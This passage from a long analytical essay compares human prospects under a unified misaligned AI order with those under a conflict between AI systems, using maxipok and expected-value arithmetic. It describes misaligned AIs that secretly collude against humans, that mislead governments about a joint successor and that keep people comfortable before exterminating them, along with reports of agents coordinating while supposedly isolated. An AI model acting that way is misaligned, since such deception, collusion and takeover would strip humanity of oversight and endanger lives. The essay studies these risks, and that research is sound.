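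If the two chances were independent, at least one motive would be present in 84 per cent of cases, almost exactly Greenblatt's original figure. But he accepts that they are correlated, and the 75 per cent comes with conditions, so the true total must be lower. That total also depends more on the tastes of unknown beings than on the AI systems' kindness. Another reader pointed out that those beings might prefer to buy a frozen copy of humanity or a zoo. Greenblatt has become somewhat less optimistic, and now gives perhaps a 35 per cent chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity or does something similarly bad to them.

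### Is a billionth of the universe cheap?

Even an AI that cared slightly about people might not give them any resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). An AI that built a shell around the sun would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its solar energy by leaving a gap for light to reach the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he says Arnault would refuse.

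Christiano draws the opposite lesson from human spending. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend much more than that on all sorts of goals, including treating fictional characters well. Arnault's refusal is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as Nesov notes about a similar analogy, nobody can afford to help in every case when such cases are common, but humanity as a whole is a single, conspicuous case.

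A more serious problem is that a billionth of the universe is enormous. The commenter who gave 10 to 15 per cent imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills, and gains 10 units from each star that people use and 1,000 from each star it uses itself. By killing eight billion people, it would lose 8 billion units, as much as it gains from using 8 million stars. The commenter thinks such an AI would slow its expansion to spare people. But a billionth of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach is 10¹³, more than a million times as many as this AI would give up to save everyone. It would spare people only if the delay took less than a millionth of a billionth of its resources.

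Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means a willingness to spend a tiny fraction of one's resources, however much that fraction could buy. People often seem to care in this way. Even fairly committed utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Critics doubt that AI systems would inherit this trait, because training rewards achieving goals and a system that ignored large gains would achieve less.

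It is therefore not enough that sparing people would take relatively few resources. The ruling systems must also still care about people when sparing them means giving up several galaxies. Greenblatt's 85 per cent seems too high for such a specific trait, although nothing in the debate shows that the trait is as rare as the pessimists believe.

### A more polarized forecast

One critic of Greenblatt's estimate expects AI systems to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. The critic's 2026 forecast, which includes futures without a takeover, gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 per cent of people and an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent. The remaining 29 per cent covers extinction and futures in which a tiny population survives in something like a zoo. If a takeover occurs, the critic expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

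The 89 per cent figure follows if the takeovers are exactly the cases in the last two groups and the middle group loses half its people on average, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 = 0.89. But this excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If such takeovers made up 5 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths would fall to about 79 per cent.

The critic's best argument is that people would fight back. If they saw the oceans about to boil, they would resist desperately, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. For billions to die and the rest to survive, the AI would have to care about people enough to spare the survivors but too little to mind the other deaths. Defences also tend to fail all at once. Hospitals limit deaths in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses.

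The critic also compares takeovers to airliner accidents, which mostly kill nobody but, when anyone dies, often kill everyone on board. The comparison illustrates the prediction but adds little support, because the pattern comes from the physics of crashes. Another argument is that current AI systems often defy people while behaving erratically, so a future system might not calmly weigh what it would give up by sparing humanity. It might instead do something disastrous for no good reason. Greenblatt allows for irrational systems, but mainly ones that fail to act on a slight kindness, not ones that set out to kill people.

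On the survival reading of maxipok, whether anyone survives matters more than how many people die. Greenblatt's figures give humanity about a 75 per cent chance of surviving a takeover, close to the 70.1 per cent in the invented odds used earlier. The critic's figures imply about 22 per cent, plus any chance that humans are kept alive in a zoo.

### Comfort as the default

Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that humans will likely live comfortably but without power, rather than suffer or go extinct. People mistreat farm animals because they profit from the process that makes the animals suffer, and they let species die out when saving them is expensive or hard to organize. A mature AI order would have no use for human labour, so it would gain nothing from exploiting people, and keeping them comfortable would take few of its resources.

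The argument still depends on the ruling AI systems caring a little about humans. Nesov thinks that training on human writing, or a partly successful attempt at alignment, might be enough for that. Most people wouldn't want to wipe out a civilization of intelligent octopuses if sparing it were safe and took almost no resources, and AI systems might feel the same about humans. If they could also keep their values from drifting, this goodwill would last indefinitely. The main danger of extinction would come earlier, while the AI systems were strong enough to fight people but not yet strong enough to ignore them.

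One reader objected that this outcome is fragile, because with slightly less goodwill people die out and with slightly more they get real power. Greenblatt's estimates suggest it is not, since an AI order that devoted anywhere from a billionth to a hundredth of its resources to people could keep them alive without giving them a large share. That range spans a factor of ten million, so the AI systems' goodwill would not have to be finely balanced.

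In another online discussion from 2026, a participant put the chance of extinction at 15 to 30 per cent and expected about 90 per cent of the remaining futures to bring permanent disempowerment. That leaves only about 7 to 8.5 per cent for anything better, even though the forecast includes futures without a violent takeover.

### How comfort could end

In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a unified order makes people comfortable and then kills them. The leading American system, Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, are both misaligned but have different goals. They secretly agree to support each other against humans, and each persuades its own country to build more weapons. In 2029 the two systems propose peace, with a joint successor, Consensus-1, to replace them both. Governments believe that Consensus-1 will work for the flourishing of America,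 China and everyone else, but it pursues a compromise between the two systems' own goals.

As each side installs the new system, more of its own infrastructure enforces the deal. Cheating therefore becomes steadily more dangerous, and the arrangement doesn't depend on trust. Once the replacement is complete, Consensus-1 has no rival.

For a while, most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and people who have lost their jobs collect a luxurious basic income. Most people conclude that Consensus-1 is aligned. But its factories keep spreading, and by 2030 people are in the way. The AI quietly infects the world's major cities with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. It keeps scans of its victims' brains for study or possible revival. These people are dead by Greenblatt's definition unless somebody eventually runs the copies.

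The AI systems in the ending were written to have almost no concern for people from the start, so the ending doesn't help to decide how likely AI systems are to care about people. It does show that good treatment is weak evidence of goodwill, because an AI order that needs time to consolidate its power has a reason to keep people content whether or not it intends to spare them.

### Why survival is cheaper than flourishing

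Even if the optimists about survival are right, people might not flourish. An AI that only wants people to stay alive has met its goal once they are safe. Greenblatt thinks that giving them a whole star later would take negligible extra resources, but one star is a tiny fraction of 10²² stars.

If sparing people took few enough resources, the AI that valued a star at 10 units in human hands and 1,000 in its own would protect all eight billion of them. It would still keep every star they didn't need, because each would be worth a hundred times more to it that way. Caring more about human lives wouldn't change this. To give humanity a large share, the AI would have to value what people might do with the stars about as much as its own projects, or have some other reason to limit its own share.

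It is plausible that a unified, misaligned order would leave people almost no chance of flourishing, but "almost no chance" can cover very different probabilities. The invented odds put the chance at 0.1 per cent. If partly shared values, a bargain that the AI systems keep, and a later change inside the order each had an independent 1 per cent chance of letting people flourish, the total would be about 3 per cent, thirty times as high.

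Partly shared values would help most if the AI systems wanted people to grow and make their own choices. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating alignment as a single scale, on which an AI that behaves well 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent nice. They think most slightly human-like preferences would not lead to even a slightly nice future. A system might like some feature of people and produce more of it without them. *AI 2027* describes a future in which bioengineered creatures, which are to humans "what corgis are to wolves", sit in imitation offices and approve of everything the AI does. People would flourish only if the AI systems shared the right values, which seems much less likely than sharing a few.

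A bargain could work even if the AI systems shared no human values. In the newer scenario from the AI Futures Project, two misaligned systems estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, so they negotiate. They take three quarters of space and leave the rest to an aligned AI that serves the United States and its allies. Humanity settles galaxies, and a quarter of the universe could reasonably count as a large part of its potential. But people get this share because a powerful AI bargains on their behalf. If every system were misaligned, people would have to make their own bargain before they lost the power to refuse.

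In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, MacAskill suggests how they might do so. He would train AI systems to be very risk-averse, pay them for their work, and create institutions that let people and AI systems make credible contracts. A risk-averse system might prefer a reliable income to a gamble on seizing everything. But the contract must still bind the AI systems when they are strong enough to break it. A new system could enforce it, as in both scenarios, but human governments could not check for themselves what that system really wanted.

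Finally, the order might change after it forms, because its values may not be settled at first. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4, the system that designs Agent-5, has a jumble of conflicting drives and postpones deciding which are its real goals. Reflection might lead such a system to care more about people, but it could equally remove what little concern it had. One of Greenblatt's readers gives a 50 per cent chance that an AI reasoning about its goals would end up pursuing only the strongest of them.

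Nesov describes a more hopeful delay, in which the first AI systems to match humans might be afraid to build a superintelligence because they wouldn't know how to align it with themselves either. If they enforced a pause, it could last for decades. They would not yet have an overwhelming advantage over people, who might regain some control during that time. One reader thought this unlikely and expected any such system to build a superintelligence anyway.

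## Human prospects in a conflict between AI systems

If every AI system in a war is misaligned, none of them is fighting to give people a future. People might still flourish if they found partners among the combatants, if the combatants exhausted one another, or if the fighting delayed a unified order long enough for people to recover. In the invented odds, the chance of flourishing after a conflict is 2 per cent. Whether that figure is reasonable depends on how likely these possibilities are and how many people the war would kill first.

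### Allies and coalitions

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the most developed argument for preferring several AI powers to one. In their thought experiment, each system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one system is aligned is 19 per cent with two systems, 65 per cent with ten, and more than 99 per cent with fifty. The aligned systems need not be a majority, since they think humanity may survive as long as a "critical mass" of the systems are aligned.

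The chances may not be independent, though. Developers tend to use similar training methods. If one method has a 10 per cent chance of working for all fifty systems and otherwise works for none, fifty systems are no more likely than one to include an ally.

A bigger problem is that the argument fails if every system is misaligned, because humans then have no allies, however many systems there are. A defender of the 2 per cent could reply that some systems might be friendly, but that is a doubt about the bleak view itself and should not be counted twice.

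Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's other argument applies even if both AIs are hostile. Small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and people might do the same if each AI wanted their help. But people would need something worth offering. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein limits his analysis of war between AIs and people to systems of roughly human power. He explains that strategic models have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills", since the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. The same limit applies to coalitions. People could be useful partners early on, while they still run factories and armies, but superintelligent rivals might have no use for them.

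Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, offers an economic version of the hope. His AIs care nothing for people but want what people produce, such as zinc. If people can move some of their production to a rival's territory, the local AI has a reason to "skim" part of the output and leave the rest. Let S be what it gains by taking everything once, s the smaller amount it gets each year after people have fled, and T what it gets each year by skimming. Let δ be the weight it gives to next year's gains compared with this year's. The AI skims if:

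δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose an AI can either take everything people have now, gaining S = 10 this year and s = 1 in each later year, or skim T = 4 every year. It skims if δ, the weight it gives next year relative to this one, is at least 0.67, so a patient AI leaves people something to live on. War makes patience less worthwhile. If an AI gives next year a weight of 0.95 but has only an even chance of still holding the territory by then, its effective δ is 0.475, and it does better by taking everything now.

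Thompson considers a similar problem, in which many AIs each have a tenuous claim to human goods and may get only one chance to take them. He argues that people could respond by producing only enough to live on until an AI paid them in advance. That works only if the AIs still need human output, and even then people would be selling materials such as zinc to AIs that owned the world, which is closer to disempowered survival than to flourishing. Thompson's model suggests that people would do better under peaceful rivals than under a monopolist, but not that they would do better in a war.

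### Exhaustion and delay

AI systems need power stations, chip factories and data centres, while people lived without any of these for thousands of years. A war that wrecked this infrastructure might therefore leave people in charge of what remained. Decolonization is a partial precedent. The European empires weakened one another in two world wars, and many of the peoples they ruled gained independence in the following decades. But the empires had relied on those peoples as workers and soldiers, and the colonized were just as capable as their rulers. Superintelligent machines would not rely on people in this way, and they would be more capable than the people they ruled.

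The AI systems would also have to exhaust each other almost completely. If one copy of one system survived with enough chips to run on, it could start rebuilding, probably faster than people could. The rivals have a reason not to destroy everything, because the winner could use captured data centres. Weapons that shut down power grids would also cut power to water pumps and hospitals.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides a little evidence about how AI systems fight. Three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Every game had a winner, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout, which slightly weakens the hope that both sides will wear each other out.

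It is weak evidence, however. When neither side won outright, Payne decided the game by the final balance between them, so the rules made mutual exhaustion an unlikely outcome. The models were also playing the roles of human leaders rather than fighting for their own goals, and newer models have since replaced them. One result is still relevant to a race between AIs. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but 75 per cent of those with one. Payne describes a model that seemed passive until a deadline threatened it with defeat, when it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. AI systems that each expect a rival to overtake them soon would also face a deadline.

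Delay could help people even if the war eventually produced a winner. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Beren Millidge points out that people who face a single all-powerful AI have only one chance to align it. If many systems share power, people can learn from failing to align the first and try again with the second and third. Suppose each year of war gave people a 0.5 per cent chance of building an aligned system strong enough to prevail. Four years would then give them about a 2 per cent chance, the same as in the invented odds.

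This requires people to keep control of enough chips and laboratories to build anything, which is plausible at the start of a conflict but much less so later. An early war might also alarm governments into shutting down the systems they could still reach. But the comparison between war and unification assumes that people have already lost control, and the earlier a war begins, the less it fits that assumption.

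Human prospects can also worsen over time. Millidge shares Bostrom's worry that competition rewards growth above everything else, which could make initially friendly AIs less friendly.

### How a war could kill people

Human armies sometimes spare civilians because each side has civilians of its own to protect. Goldstein explains that such restraint depends on "focal points", obvious similarities that let enemies settle on a limit, such as not bombing cities, without much discussion. He worries that AIs and people would lack focal points because AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory. The problem is worse in a war between AIs, because neither side would have civilians the other could threaten in retaliation. People would be bystanders living next to the power stations and data centres that both sides wanted to destroy.

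The fighting could also spread well beyond the original rivals. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which a robotics company shoots down foreign spy drones, launches a counterattack without permission and then fights its own government. The precedent alarms robotics companies elsewhere, and civil wars break out in many countries at once. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures more generally that a single agent with an incentive to start a confrontation may be enough to make some conflict unavoidable, because its first move forces the others to react. The story and the conjecture show how escalation might work, but they provide no basis for estimating how likely it is.

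In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt warns that even AIs that would rather not hurt anyone might do so if several of them were competing in a huge industrial race and couldn't coordinate. Delaying to spare people would take less than a billionth of the resources of an AI that ruled alone, but it could be far more damaging to an AI with competitors.

Suppose that two equally large AI systems double their industry every year, and one pauses for a month to move people to safety. Its rival is then about 6 per cent larger. If the two later divide the universe in proportion to their size, the system that paused gets about 48.6 per cent instead of 50, a loss more than ten million times a billionth of the total. If industry doubles every month, the system that paused gets only a third, and its rival may by then be strong enough to conquer it. An AI with only a slight concern for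 people would spare them in the first situation and probably not in the other two.

One fast-growing system would be enough to cause this kind of damage. Greenblatt notes that if only some AIs want rapid expansion, it will happen unless they reach an agreement with the others or the others fight to stop it. He also thinks that a larger number of rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from killing many people, for example by releasing a pandemic. This is the arithmetic of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment in reverse. If each of ten systems had an independent 5 per cent chance of gaining from a massacre, the chance that at least one would gain is about 40 per cent. A single enemy may need to release a pathogen successfully only once, while an ally has to be strong enough to protect people from every other system.

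Conflict between AI systems could endanger human bystanders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore concede that gambling once on a single AI being aligned might be safer, depending on how likely persistent conflict is.

Human wars have occasionally been good for animals. Rare cranes winter in the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea because the standoff keeps most people out. But no war has given animals a say in how people use the land, and the cranes could lose their refuge if the two countries made peace and built on it. Comparing people in an AI war to these cranes is too pessimistic if the AIs are only somewhat stronger than humanity, because people are much better than cranes at noticing and using an opportunity. If the AIs are vastly stronger, a war might leave people a refuge in an area neither side could hold, but they would still be far from controlling their future.

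### Why the rivals might side with each other

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis argues against the idea that humans could play misaligned AIs off against one another. People might hope to do this because systems that don't share humanity's goals probably don't share each other's either. Powerful groups that hate each other often still cooperate to exploit weaker ones, and Ruthenis thinks this is because the powerful can negotiate with each other faster and in more detail.

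Ruthenis illustrates this with a member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land attracts two rival colonial powers. The tribesman offers to help one side trap the other in exchange for protection. The offer is sensible, and the colonizers take it home to consider. But before they next meet the tribesman, they meet their enemies many times to argue over territory and trade. Each side hints at the tribe's offer to gain some advantage, until both know about the plot. The enemy then makes a better counter-offer, and the two powers divide the land between them. They can do this without liking or trusting each other more than they do the tribe.

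AI systems might have a further advantage in making deals with each other. Ruthenis suggests that superintelligences could work out how to specify their goals precisely, build a joint successor that pursues a weighted mixture of those goals, and hand over all their resources to it. As with Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, people could not check whether such a successor included their interests. The AIs could include people in the deal anyway, but every additional party would leave less for the others.

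According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated with one another. Most of the activity came from a single model, however, so it is little evidence of how rivals with different goals would behave.

One reader of Ruthenis's essay replied that AIs which share some human values would naturally form a coalition around those values, much as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War, and that the fully misaligned AIs might unite in response, but only out of necessity. This objection is fair if the AIs vary widely in how misaligned they are, but it offers little hope if none of them cares enough about people to form a coalition on their behalf.

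Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that AIs could keep bargains with each other. The stronger system could accept the weaker one's concessions and still gain by attacking later, so the weaker one has no reason to concede anything. They could solve this problem by building a successor that both could verify, but they would have to survive long enough to build it. Neither possibility is encouraging for people. If the AIs can make binding deals, they will probably merge into a unified order that leaves people out. If they can't, the war is more likely to be long and destructive.

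### How a conflict might end

An AI conflict can end in conquest, merger, stalemate or mutual destruction. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modelled when conquest is likely. Their model has two AIs, which take the same time, TT, to become capable of attacking or defending. The second AI starts LT later than the first. The first AI needs time AT to prepare and carry out an attack, and the second needs time DT to prepare a defence.

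The earliest possible attack comes at TT + AT, and the earliest possible defence at LT + TT + DT. The attack succeeds if it comes first. Since TT appears on both sides, it cancels out, and a single winner emerges if:

AT < LT + DT

The condition favours the attacker, because the second AI has to make up for its late start as well as prepare its defence. If the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes about 6 and a defence takes about 3, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag averages only 15 days and an attack takes 30, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also imagine someone who expects a lag of months but expects an attack and a defence to take days each. With the probabilities they choose, the chance of a single winner is at least 92 per cent.

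One provisional argument is that defence will be slow compared with attack, at least at first. If a computer system has a hundred flaws, and the attacker and defender have each found one, there is only a 1 per cent chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. As both sides invest more, defenders do better because they can eventually find and repair nearly all the flaws.

An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 40 and a failed attack at 20. Attacking is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 25 per cent. If failure were no worse than peace, any chance of success would be enough. More rivals also discourage an attack, because the attacker has to divide its effort and defeat all of them before they can defend themselves. If the attacker had an independent 92 per cent chance of beating each of nine rivals,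 it would have only a 47 per cent chance of beating them all.

The model does not specify what would happen to people. It treats an attack mainly as a cyberattack that permanently disables a rival, and such a war might end within days with few human deaths. It would also leave the winner in control of most of the world's hardware, still intact, and so create a unified AI order. A quick war is probably the least deadly kind, but it offers little hope of exhausting the AI systems or delaying unification.

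If no single system can win, the outcome depends on what the survivors do next. Millidge uses multiplayer strategy games as a guide. In these games, players gang up on whoever is ahead, and the alliances tend to settle into two blocs of nearly equal strength that fight each other for the rest of the game. Real AIs have more to gain from peace than players do, so Millidge thinks the obvious solution is a deal to share the universe in proportion to each side's power on Earth. That would spare people a permanent war, but they would get almost none of the universe because they would have almost no power.

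### Splitting the 2 per cent

A lasting deal between misaligned AIs can produce a unified order, just as a conquest can. A conflict between them is therefore partly a slower and more dangerous route to the future people were hoping to avoid.

Suppose a war has a 1.95 per cent chance of ending in recovery, in which the AIs lose their power and people go on to flourish. It has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a unified order, in which people have the same prospects as if that order had formed without a war. In the remaining 48.05 per cent of cases, the war kills everyone.

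| How the conflict ends | Chance | Flourishing | Disempowered survival | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 1.95% | 1.95% | 0% | 0% |
| Later unified order | 50% | 0.05% | 35% | 14.95% |
| Extinction in the war | 48.05% | 0% | 0% | 48.05% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **2%** | **35%** | **63%** |

Nearly all of the chance that humans flourish after a war between AI systems comes from the possibility of recovery. Without recovery, that chance is 0.05 per cent, half of what immediate unification would offer, because people would first have to survive the war and would then face the same poor odds. In that case, maxipok would favour unification even on the flourishing reading.

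The split assumes that an order that emerges from a war would treat people the same way as any other order would. If the most ruthless systems tend to win wars, people's prospects under the winner would be worse. A conflict without any chance of recovery would be the better choice only if the later order gave people more than a 0.2 per cent chance of flourishing, which is twice the chance under an order that formed peacefully. It is hard to see why a war would have that effect.

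Recovery doesn't have to be likely, though. Let r be the chance of recovery, u the chance of a later unified order, and f the chance of flourishing under any unified order. Conflict gives people the better chance of flourishing if r + uf is greater than f, or:

r > (1 − u) × f

With u at 50 per cent and f at 0.1 per cent, a recovery chance of just over 0.05 per cent, or one in two thousand, is enough. Someone who is sure that a unified order is hopeless therefore needs only a very small chance of recovery in the alternative. The required chance rises quickly if the order is less hopeless. With f at 3 per cent, the chance of recovery must exceed 1.5 per cent, and once f passes 3.9 per cent, even the full 1.95 per cent is too little.

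### What would support a chance of recovery

A figure near 2 per cent can look reasonable when it comes from several moderate guesses:

1. There is a 20 per cent chance that the AIs disable one another completely, with no working copy left.
2. If they do, there is a 40 per cent chance that enough people survive to keep a society going.
3. There is a 50 per cent chance that the survivors rebuild an advanced civilization instead of gradually dying out.
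4. There is a 50 per cent chance that they then avoid losing control to AI a second time.

Multiplying these guesses together gives 2 per cent. If each guess is twice as high as it should be, the result falls to 0.125 per cent. Conflict would still be preferable if people had a 0.1 per cent chance of flourishing under the unified order, but not if they had a 0.3 per cent chance.

Researchers could gather better evidence for some of these steps. Simulated wars could test whether AI systems with goals of their own tend to destroy their rivals' hardware or capture it, if the rules allowed both sides to lose. Security researchers could study how many places a hunted system could hide a working copy, and how much surviving industry it would need to recover. Research on food and water supplies could show how many people would live through years without electricity. The last step is harder to study,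 because survivors would have good reason to fear AI, but they might also find old chips and model files in the ruins, and some of their neighbours might want to use them.

The existing evidence is much thinner. Payne's games track how the players fare and end when one wins, so they don't show what a defeated or exhausted AI would do next. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model predicts whether there will be a single winner but includes no human population. Thompson shows how people might keep part of their output under AI rule, but not how they might regain power. There is a plausible story in which people recover, but hardly any reason to put the probability at 2 per cent rather than 0.02 per cent. At 0.02 per cent, the conflict would give people a worse chance of flourishing than the unified order would.

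## Where the rule and expected value disagree

Even with exact odds for every outcome, maxipok and expected value can favour opposite choices between an AI conflict and a unified AI order, because only expected value depends on how good each outcome is.

### A safer world with a worse future

The clearest example in *Beyond Existential Risk* is called Strong World Government. In it, small terrorist groups can make biological weapons that would kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to unite under a strong world government. Uniting would reduce the risk that bioterrorists wipe out humanity this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently tighten control over citizens, making civilization 5 per cent less valuable at every future time.

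A civilization that keeps 95 per cent of its value has not suffered an existential catastrophe, so maxipok recommends the world government. MacAskill and Assadi's formula, which divides an action's effect into existential impact and trajectory impact, shows why this is a mistake. Let civilization without a world government have a value of 1. Forming the government raises the probability of avoiding catastrophe from 0.99 to 1, but lowers the value of a future without catastrophe from 1 to 0.95:

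(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

The harm is five times the benefit. The world government would be worthwhile if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent, or made civilization less than 1 per cent worse. Neither threshold matters under Maxipok. The rule would still recommend the government if the loss were 30 per cent, and would reject it only if the loss were drastic enough to be a catastrophe itself.

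Like this world government, a unified AI order would permanently fix who holds power, and under the invented odds used earlier it carries a much lower risk of extinction than a conflict does. But people would probably lose far more than 5 per cent of what they could have had, so a follower of maxipok can reject the order by classing the loss as a catastrophe. Whether that is the right choice depends on how much value would remain under the order.

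Both cases assume that the loss is permanent. A sceptic might object that only extinction has permanent effects and that even a global dictatorship eventually ends. MacAskill and Assadi reply that AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely. They also think that whoever first settles a star system might be able to hold it for good, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances and defenders could hide behind dust clouds or threaten to destroy its resources.

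Even if the sceptic were right, that would only support a rule narrower than maxipok: to maximize the chance that a civilization of human origin survives. An AI takeover would not end such a civilization, even if it killed every human. Someone who followed this rule would have little reason to work on AI alignment, and would prefer unification to a war that might destroy the AI systems as well.

### What life without power is worth

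To compare the two AI futures by expected value, let flourishing be worth 1, extinction 0 and disempowered survival d. With the invented odds, the expected values are:

Unified AI order: 0.001 + 0.70d

AI conflict: 0.02 + 0.35d

Conflict is better when d is below 0.019 ÷ 0.35, or about 5.4 per cent.

| Value of disempowered survival (d) | Unified AI order | AI conflict | Better future | Reading of maxipok that agrees |
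|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001 | 0.02 | Conflict | Flourishing |
| 1% | 0.008 | 0.0235 | Conflict | Flourishing |
| 20% | 0.141 | 0.09 | Unified order | Survival |
| 80% | 0.561 | 0.30 | Unified order | Survival |

Maxipok implies choosing conflict in every row under the flourishing reading and unification in every row under the survival reading, so each reading is right for only some values of d.

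d may be easier to think about as a gamble. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-term future, MacAskill (2025) measures a future's value by comparing it with a gamble between extinction and the best future humanity could feasibly reach. If we replace that best future with flourishing, d is 5.4 per cent when guaranteed disempowered survival is exactly as good as a 5.4 per cent chance of flourishing and a 94.6 per cent chance of extinction. Anyone who thinks guaranteed disempowered survival is better than this gamble should prefer unification, given these odds.

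Many people would probably prefer the guarantee if it meant a comfortable enclave, and the gamble if the guarantee meant a miserable remnant. But they have to judge which prospect is better for the world, not which they would be willing to choose. As MacAskill points out, a gamble can be the better prospect even if it would be wrong to take it on other people's behalf.

The threshold is low because conflict lowers the chance of disempowered survival by 35 percentage points and raises the chance of flourishing by only 1.9 points. If the chance of flourishing after a conflict were 0.2 per cent instead of 2, the threshold would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

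The formula shows what the survival reading misses when d is 1 per cent. If survival counts as OK, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.701 under the unified order and 0.37 in the conflict. The average value of a future without catastrophe is 0.008 ÷ 0.701 = 0.0114 under the order and 0.0235 ÷ 0.37 = 0.0635 in the conflict, where a larger proportion of the surviving futures are flourishing ones. With the order as the baseline, choosing conflict has these effects:

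Existential impact: (0.37 − 0.701) × 0.0114 = −0.0038

Trajectory impact: 0.37 × (0.0635 − 0.0114) = +0.0193

The total is +0.0155, but under the survival reading only the loss of 0.0038 counts. The better choice here increases the risk of catastrophe, so the case also contradicts the precise version of maxipok that MacAskill and Assadi attack. According to that version, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is nearly the best overall is also nearly the best at reducing that risk.

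The sizes of the existential and trajectory impacts depend on the baseline. MacAskill and Assadi use an action that only wastes the available time or money as their baseline, but a choice between two AI futures has no such neutral option. If conflict is the baseline, choosing unification has an existential impact of +0.0210 and a trajectory impact of −0.0365. The total is still 0.0155 in favour of conflict.

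On the flourishing reading, the formula itself can give the wrong answer because it assigns zero value to every catastrophe. At d = 20 per cent, it puts the impact of choosing conflict at +0.019, but the true difference in expected value is −0.051. The 0.07 gap (0.35 × 0.2) is the value of the disempowered survival that conflict gives up.

A follower of maxipok could avoid both mistakes by choosing a reading based on the value of d. *Against Maxipok* describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future "roughly as bad as human extinction". Disempowered survival fits that description if d is 1 per cent, but probably not if it is 20 per cent. The rule would then favour conflict in the first case and unification in the second, as expected value does.

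The rule can fail at values in between. Suppose a future counts as a catastrophe if it loses more than 90 per cent of the value of flourishing. At d = 8 per cent, disempowered survival is a catastrophe and the rule recommends conflict, although unification has the higher expected value (0.057 against 0.048). If the cut-off is a 50 per cent loss, the rule gives the same wrong recommendation whenever d is between 5.4 and 50 per cent. No fixed cut-off would always work, because the break-even value of d changes with the odds.

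### Do futures fall into two groups?

These mistakes would disappear if no likely future had a middling value. MacAskill and Assadi define Dichotomy as the claim that likely futures are either close to worthless or extremely good, with little in between, and that nothing people do could change this. Maxipok then follows if people can change the chance of ending up in the worthless group and if differences within each group are very small compared with the gap between the groups.

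In the choice between AI war and AI unification, a value of 6 per cent of flourishing is too large to count as "very small". The two futures differ about 18 times as much in their chance of disempowered survival as in their chance of flourishing, so unification is better if disempowered survival is worth 6 per cent as much as flourishing.

MacAskill and Assadi examine three possible reasons to believe Dichotomy. They have different implications for d if people keep only a small share of the future, such as 0.01 per cent of the stars.

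Good societies may converge, so that a civilization good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might eventually achieve 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator could learn what was valuable and not care, or could avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Wealth might help, because selfish wants tend to run out. Someone who already owns a galaxy gains little comfort from a second, so even a weak wish to do good might determine how they use the second. But some selfish wants, such as living as long as possible, may never run out, and people may be wrong about what is good and, for example, fill the universe with temples to their god.

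Even if people converged on the best values, they could apply them only to their own share of resources. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.01 per cent share makes d equal to 0.01 per cent, so conflict is better. People would need about 5.4 per cent of the stars to reverse this. Disempowered survival could be worth nearly as much as flourishing if the ruling AI systems also converged on the best values. But a misaligned system could be as indifferent to those values as the dictator. The point about wants that can be fully satisfied may even count against people, because the AI systems may want nothing more for humans once everyone is safe.

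Another possible reason is a low upper limit on value, which would make d high if a comfortable enclave came close to it. "No Easy Eutopia", an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in *Better Futures*, gives a common-sense utopia an illustrative value of 0.8 of the best feasible future if value has a low limit, and 0.0001 if it has none. If an enclave were as good as that utopia, and flourishing meant the best feasible future, someone who gave the limited view at least a 7 per cent chance of being right would have an average d above the break-even value.

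That average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on both views. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this assumption arbitrary and think the difference should probably count for more on the unlimited view. If it counted for ten times as much, the limited view would need a 42 per cent chance of being right before unification became the better choice.

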